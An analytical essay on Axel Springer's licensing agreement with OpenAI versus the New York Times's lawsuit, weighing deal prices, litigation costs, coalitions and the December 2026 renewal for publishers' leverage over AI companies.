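Even a correct link brings a publisher traffic only if people click it. Heßler (2026) reports in *KI-generierte Antworten bei der Informationssuche* that about a fifth of people in Germany follow links in AI summaries only occasionally or never, and that people click links in tools such as ChatGPT much less often than those in AI summaries. Nada Arnot, a marketing executive at The Economist, said in December 2025 that the promised traffic from language models "hasn't materialized" (quoted in Digiday's *Dow Jones, Business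 Insider and other publishers on AI-driven search*). None of the citation studies counted visits. The agreement has probably made Welt more prominent in ChatGPT, but how many readers or subscribers this brought Axel Springer is not public.

### What Axel Springer does besides licensing

Döpfner never treated the OpenAI agreement as sufficient protection. His main advice to publishers is to leave rewriting to AI, as he told Fortune, and focus on original reporting. In London he urged them to spend what they save through AI on finding out things nobody knew before.

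The advice is partly sound. Aggregated news is the easiest kind for a chatbot to replace, and an AI company cannot generate a leaked document or an interview by training a larger model. But once a scoop is published, other outlets can report the same facts and a chatbot can cite those outlets instead, as the BBC's experience suggests. Original reporting gives OpenAI a reason to keep paying for fast and reliable access, but readers may still have no reason to visit the publisher's site.

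Döpfner addressed the risk of being bypassed more directly in June 2025, at a strategy meeting with 100 executives in Berlin. "Dependence on search and social is a weakness," he said, according to MediaPost's *Axel Springer Hopes To Build A New AI-Driven Business*. "Owning the audience is a strength." He said the business model of maximising clicks and advertising was over, and he wanted more readers to come straight to Axel Springer's own sites. That aim is in some tension with the agreement he had signed 18 months earlier, which pays Axel Springer to supply articles to ChatGPT, another intermediary between the publisher and its readers.

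Business Insider is an example of what Döpfner was worried about. The site had long relied on clicks. In *Axel Springer’s CEO — and biggest star — is chasing his next deal*, Tani (2025) reports that the collapse of search and social media traffic shrank its audience and that Axel Springer laid off 20% of the site's staff. Tani does not blame ChatGPT, and Döpfner was cutting costs at other titles too. Still, the licence money did not prevent the layoffs, and a fee based on ChatGPT's use of articles was never likely to replace visitors lost from Google and Facebook.

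Döpfner made the use of AI close to compulsory at Axel Springer. In July 2025 he told an all-staff meeting that "you only have to explain if you didn’t use AI", according to MediaPost's *Axel Springer Tells Staff They Only Have To Explain*. Darcy (2025), who reviewed a video of the meeting, reported in *Axel Springer’s A.I. Edict* Döpfner's blunt message that the company's future depended on everyone adopting the technology. If this works, it lowers the cost of producing journalism, so a newsroom can survive on fewer visits. But it does not bring the visits back, and competitors can buy the same tools.

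His other answer was to find income that did not depend on people visiting news sites. At the June meeting he called for a "high-margin, hyper-growth business" outside journalism and marketing, as "a strategic hedge", and he wanted to double the company's value within five years. Axel Springer had done this once before, when online classified advertising threatened newspapers. Döpfner invested in it early, and the job and property portals became very profitable. But in April 2025 he closed a deal to spin off the classifieds business, which left a smaller, debt-free company that relied more heavily on news. Later that year he privately told senior staff that he would consider selling some of the media brands if somebody made a compelling offer.

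## Which strategy gives publishers more leverage

A publisher has leverage over an AI company if it can get a better price and better terms by withholding something the company wants or credibly threatening to harm it. Axel Springer could withhold fresh articles and paywalled text. The Times could do the same, and by suing it also threatened OpenAI with billions in damages and a court order to destroy its models. Withholding articles gives a publisher leverage only if OpenAI would miss them, and suing adds to it only if OpenAI thinks it might lose.

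### The joint front that fell apart in 2023

For a few months in 2023, the two publishers looked likely to make the threat together. Barry Diller, chairman of IAC, whose subsidiary Dotdash Meredith publishes People and other magazines, was urging publishers to take on the AI companies. He named Döpfner as an ally, according to a Hollywood Reporter article reposted by Storyfa. In July, Smith (2023) reported in *Publishers want billions, not millions, from AI* that a coalition including IAC, the Times, Axel Springer and News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, was nearly ready. The coalition could sue as well as lobby, and its members thought AI companies owed the industry billions. The technology companies seemed to hope eight-figure payouts would be enough. Facebook had reportedly paid more than $20 million a year to the Times and $10 million to the Journal under an earlier news programme.

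In August the Times decided not to join the coalition. Semafor expected the decision to push publishers towards separate deals (*New York Times drops out of AI coalition*, 2023). One of its sources said the Times had never committed to joining. The coalition later collapsed because of "conflicting business incentives within the industry", according to an Axios report quoted by CJR.

The Times had decided to act on its own four months before Döpfner made his deal in December, so it would be unfair to accuse him of breaking ranks. But the roughly $13 million a year he reportedly got was much closer to what the technology companies had hoped to pay than to what the coalition had wanted.

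### What a publisher gains by signing early

A publisher that signs early gets guaranteed income and avoids the cost of a lawsuit. It may also get some say over terms that later publishers have to accept, such as how ChatGPT credits its sources.

A publisher that licenses early may get the only deal OpenAI offers in its country. Madhav Chinnappa, a consultant who spent over a decade at Google, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI seems to sign one publisher per country, usually the largest. The United States is an exception, since OpenAI has signed several publishers there. But if the pattern holds for Germany, a rival that waited for the courts might have lost its chance at a deal when Axel Springer signed.

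Danielle Coffey, who runs the News/Media Alliance, called the Axel Springer deal "a good start in setting benchmarks for payment", according to AIPressRoom's *Journalists Had ‘No Idea’ About OpenAI’s Deal to Use Their Stories*. Her organisation has an interest in praising such deals, because it cites licences in court as proof that a market exists. In 2024 The Rebooting, a newsletter on the media business, gave a gloomier defence of signing. It argued that the Times could fight because it had a sustainable business, but that a publisher like Vox Media should realistically take the money, because it could threaten OpenAI with little more than the loss of new restaurant reviews from its site Eater.

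In a piece for Nieman Lab, Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, a professor of communication at the University of Copenhagen, put Axel Springer's licensing fee at about $10 million a year, which he calculated was well under 1% of its media revenue. He expected falling print sales to affect the company far more. The fee is nearly all profit, since Axel Springer would have produced the articles anyway, but a company of that size could have done without it, so it was not forced to sign and could have held out for more.

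Nielsen also predicted that most publishers would never get a meaningful offer. One Man and His Blog (2023) had warned in the week of the announcement that such deals would consolidate the power of big publishers.

### What the Times gets for its legal bill

A lawsuit, unlike a licence, gives a publisher access to discovery, in which each side must hand over internal documents. The Times and the other plaintiffs used it to obtain the emails in which OpenAI's head of ChatGPT called the company's products a threat to publishers. Davies and Guaglione reported that the unsealed material could encourage more lawsuits and strengthen publishers in licensing talks. If so, it also helps publishers that did not sue, including Axel Springer.

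Litigation is expensive but bearable for the Times. Its publisher, A. G. Sulzberger, said in June 2026 that it had cost over $20 million, a figure that covers both the suit against OpenAI and Microsoft and the one against the AI search company Perplexity (Tobitt, 2026, *New York Times chief*). The generative AI litigation costs listed in the company's financial filings total more than $28 million. The company spent $3.8 million on this litigation in the third quarter of 2026, about 3% of its operating profit of $121.9 million, according to an article on a Japanese media trade site (久遠, 2026, *ニューヨーク・タイムズ、デジタル購読者42万人純増で総購読者1376万人に 営業利益16.4%増*).

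OpenAI therefore can't expect to win by exhausting the Times's money, which makes the threat credible, but it could exhaust almost any other publisher's. In the same speech, given to news executives in Marseille and published by the Reuters Institute, Sulzberger acknowledged that most news organisations lack the resources to enforce their rights in court and that AI companies are doubtless aware of it.

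In *New York Times publisher A. G. Sulzberger on why (and how)*, Sulzberger called licensing "reasonable" but urged publishers to "deal carefully". He said they should ask whether the payment is anywhere near fair value and whether they keep a meaningful say over how AI companies use their work. He thought the companies had "extraordinary leverage" because they had already taken the articles and meant to use them regardless. From the small size of reported deals, he estimated that less than half of 1% of private American AI investment goes to the people whose work supplies the data. As a litigant, Sulzberger has good reason to call the price too low, but his advice is compatible with what Döpfner said in London, where he accepted that publishers could license and sue in parallel.

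### What AI companies have reportedly paid

If lawsuits strengthen publishers, prices should have risen after the Times sued. The reported figures offer a rough test.

| Publisher | AI company | When reported | Reported value per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axel Springer | OpenAI | December 2023 | about $13 million |
| News Corp | Google | spring 2024 | $5–6 million |
| Dotdash Meredith | OpenAI | May 2024 | about $16 million |
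| News Corp | OpenAI | May 2024 | about $50 million |
| The New York Times | Amazon | 2025 | $20–25 million |
| News Corp | Meta | 2026 | up to $50 million |

The figure for News Corp and OpenAI is based on a five-year total of $250 million in GZERO Media's *Publishers are cashing in on AI*; other reports give a higher total. The Wall Street Journal reported the Amazon fee, and Tobitt's *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (2026), a running list of deals and lawsuits, includes the Meta fee. Only the Dotdash Meredith figure comes from a company's public accounts. Nielsen warns that headline sums can mix cash with credits and projected shares of revenue.

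News Corp signed with OpenAI five months after the Times sued, for almost four times Axel Springer's annual fee. It was not suing OpenAI, and said at the time, "we are wooing not suing". The Times's lawsuit may have made OpenAI keener to sign another large American publisher. But Dotdash Meredith signed in the same month for only slightly more than Axel Springer, despite annual revenue of about $1.5 billion. OpenAI may have wanted The Wall Street Journal more than it wanted recipes and celebrity news. The figures are consistent with lawsuits raising prices, but the publishers and their content differ too much for the comparison to prove it.

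The Times's licence with Amazon shows more clearly that a publisher can sue one AI company and still sell to another. Like the OpenAI agreement, it covers both training and display. If Amazon paid at an even rate from the announcement in May 2025, it had paid the Times at least $30 million by late November 2026, about as much as the Times's whole legal bill. The annual fee is also higher than the one Axel Springer receives, though not much higher than what Facebook reportedly paid the Times before today's AI chatbots existed.

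### An illustration of how likely a win has to be

Suppose a publisher in the Times's position could have signed with OpenAI on Axel Springer's reported terms, worth $39 million over three years. Suing would mean giving up that sum and spending $28 million on lawyers, for a total cost of $67 million. If a win brings $1 billion and a loss brings nothing, the lawsuit breaks even at a 6.7% chance of winning ($67 million divided by $1 billion).

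That break-even chance is low, but it depends mostly on the assumed award. With an award of $100 million, the publisher would need a 67% chance of winning. A larger forgone fee would also raise the break-even chance. At News Corp's reported rate, three years of payments would total $150 million, and the publisher would need a 17.8% chance of winning a $1 billion award.

The publisher also needs a better chance of winning if the award is delayed. If $1 billion arrives six years after the suit began, and the publisher could have earned 8% a year on the money, the award is worth about $630 million at the start. The publisher then needs an almost 11% chance of winning. It would also have to pay for a trial and appeals, which the $28 million does not include.

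The calculation leaves out settlement, which is how many lawsuits end. A publisher that settles may get less than a jury would award, but it gets the money sooner and may get a licensing deal as well. The calculation also counts losing only as an expense to the publisher that sued, but a ruling that OpenAI needs no licence could lower the price of every later deal, including those of publishers that had no part in the case.

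A local newspaper cannot afford to risk $28 million on a lawsuit, whatever the odds of winning, and OpenAI has probably not offered it a licensing deal that it would give up by suing. Its best chance of suing is to join other publishers and share the costs, as several groups have done.

### Whether deals help lawsuits or weaken them

John Herrman, a technology columnist at New York Magazine, thought the agreement revealed some weakness in OpenAI's position. In *What Do AI Companies Want With the Media?*, quoted in Pam (2024), he observed that a company supposedly about to take over the economy must first "pay for a big subscription to Politico Pro". The payment makes sense as a hedge. OpenAI maintains that it doesn't need permission, but buys it from some publishers in case a court disagrees.

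If Herrman is right, publishers had good leverage while the law was uncertain, and Döpfner was sensible to use it. OpenAI will not pay to hedge against losing in court once it has won. But the hedge was valuable only because somebody might sue, so publishers that sign licensing deals depend partly on the threat of lawsuits from others.

Jessica Lessin, founder of the technology publication The Information, argued in The Atlantic in May 2024 that the deals "amount to settling without litigation". She wrote that publishers were failing to defend their property and were trading their credibility "for a little cash", according to Digiday's *The pros and cons of publishers’ AI licensing deals*. A week later The Atlantic announced its own deal with OpenAI. The Atlantic's chief executive, Nicholas Thompson, took the opposite view in an interview quoted by Willison (2024), saying that by "setting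 a market" The Atlantic made it easier for other publishers to get deals and more likely that the Times would win. His point about the Times is the licensing-market argument, which depends on how Judge Stein treats training.

Lessin's comparison with a settlement is a good one, but whether settling early is a mistake depends on the price and on what the publisher gives up. The more serious worry here is that a publisher stops being a threat to AI companies once they pay it. The Decoder suggested in December 2023 that the money "could silence Springer as a globally relevant media player".

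Döpfner was still speaking publicly about copyright four months later, when he told a London audience that the law was inadequate. But Axel Springer has not sued OpenAI, and the wider pattern supports The Decoder's suspicion. When members of the News/Media Alliance were preparing a copyright suit against an AI company they would not name, Semafor reported that many members had OpenAI licences that made it difficult to sue OpenAI directly. Not all members agreed to join the suit. Each deal can therefore supply evidence for the Times while removing a possible co-plaintiff, and OpenAI can choose which publishers to remove.

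### Döpfner's friends in technology

Some critics think Döpfner is too close to technology executives to bargain hard with them. Alan Rusbridger, a former editor of The Guardian, writes in *Mathias Döpfner* (Rusbridger, 2026) that Axel Springer gave its annual award to the investor Peter Thiel despite protests from more than 120 employees. Thiel is a friend of Döpfner's and helped put the news site Gawker out of business. Earlier winners include Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman, whose company pays Axel Springer for its journalism. Tanit Koch, a former editor of Bild, wrote in an article about Axel Springer's purchase of The Telegraph that Döpfner is on texting terms with Musk and that Thiel put $50 million into a venture capital fund run by one of Döpfner's sons.

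At the ceremony, Döpfner mocked protesters for treating Axel Springer as "the epicentre of evil", and said sarcastically that the event might have passed without protest if the company had invited antisemites, Islamists and the bosses of organised crime. In an article by the German news agency dpa, *Springer-Chef Döpfner über Medien*, he called Thiel probably by far the most influential German of our time. That may justify the prize, but it does not address whether a publisher can threaten people its chief executive celebrates.

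The evidence is mixed on whether Döpfner's friendship with Altman weakened his leverage. Knowing Altman may have helped him get a deal in two months, and the reported price is close to what OpenAI pays Dotdash Meredith, so there is no sign that the friendship lowered it. Axel Springer has also sued Google for a great deal of money, but OpenAI might still doubt that Döpfner would do the same to Altman, which would weaken any threat to sue.

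### Publishers that do both

By 2026 publishers were deciding separately for each AI company whether to sign or sue. An article reposted by The Greek Courier (2025) reports at least 72 licensing deals in two years. It also reports that The Atlantic licenses its journalism to OpenAI while suing Cohere, another developer of language models. The Times licenses to Amazon and is suing OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity. A publisher that does both can use its licence as proof of a fair price and its lawsuit to show that it will not accept less.

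A publisher that sues an AI company can also end up licensing its journalism to that company. The Brazilian newspaper Folha sued OpenAI and then settled by signing a commercial agreement with it, as Tobitt reported in June 2026. Folha had just announced a separate deal with Google. It evidently had enough leverage to get OpenAI to sign, but outsiders don't know the terms, so they can't tell whether Folha got a better deal than it would have by negotiating without a lawsuit.

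Almost the whole Danish news industry bargains through one organisation, DPCMO, instead of negotiating separately. By early 2026, no Danish publisher had signed with OpenAI. DPCMO's chief executive, Karen Rønde, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI does not dispute having trained on Danish articles "but they will not pay for it". DPCMO announced a lawsuit in February 2026. Bargaining together prevented OpenAI from making a separate deal with the largest Danish publisher, but it did not make OpenAI need Danish news. A similar group in Germany or the United States would have had more journalism to withhold.

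The broadest joint effort is the Standards for Publisher Usage Rights coalition (SPUR), which The Guardian, the Financial Times, the BBC, Sky News and The Telegraph launched in February 2026. The New York Times joined in October along with more than 40 others, according to Tobitt (2026), in *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*. The Times had stayed out of Diller's coalition in August 2023, but SPUR asks less of its members because it does not negotiate or license for them. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news* that SPUR writes shared rules and technical standards. The first of these lets AI developers record each time they retrieve, use, cite or display an article and report it to the publisher. Such records would help publishers who are paid per use check their payments, and help those without a licence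 document their losses.

Axel Springer now owns the Telegraph, a founding member of SPUR, a coalition that the Times has also joined. *Axel Springer promises 'AI-powered transformation' as it completes Telegraph deal* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the purchase was completed on 30 June 2026. SPUR had launched more than four months earlier, so Döpfner did not choose the Telegraph's membership. That membership also does not commit the rest of Axel Springer to anything, since members remain free to make their own deals.

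### The renewal due in December 2026

If the OpenAI agreement runs for three years, as Fortune (2023) and others reported, it ends this month. Neither company appears to have announced a renewal by 5 December.

Axel Springer can threaten to withdraw Welt, the German source ChatGPT cites most, and to end access to the group's paywalled articles. But rival chatbots rely more on other German media, so OpenAI could replace much of what it would lose. Axel Springer can no longer withhold its archive, but it has bought The Telegraph since 2023 and could add the major British newspaper to the offer, unless existing contracts prevent it.

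While the motions in the Times case are undecided, Axel Springer and OpenAI each have reasons both to make a deal now and to wait. A ruling for the publishers would raise the price Axel Springer could get, and a ruling for OpenAI would lower it. With a short extension, or a contract that lets either side reopen the price after the ruling, they would not have to guess how Stein will rule. OpenAI is still making deals with publishers in the meantime. On 3 December it announced in *OpenAI and Future renew strategic partnership on specialist content* (2026) that it had renewed its partnership with Future, a British publisher of specialist magazines and websites.
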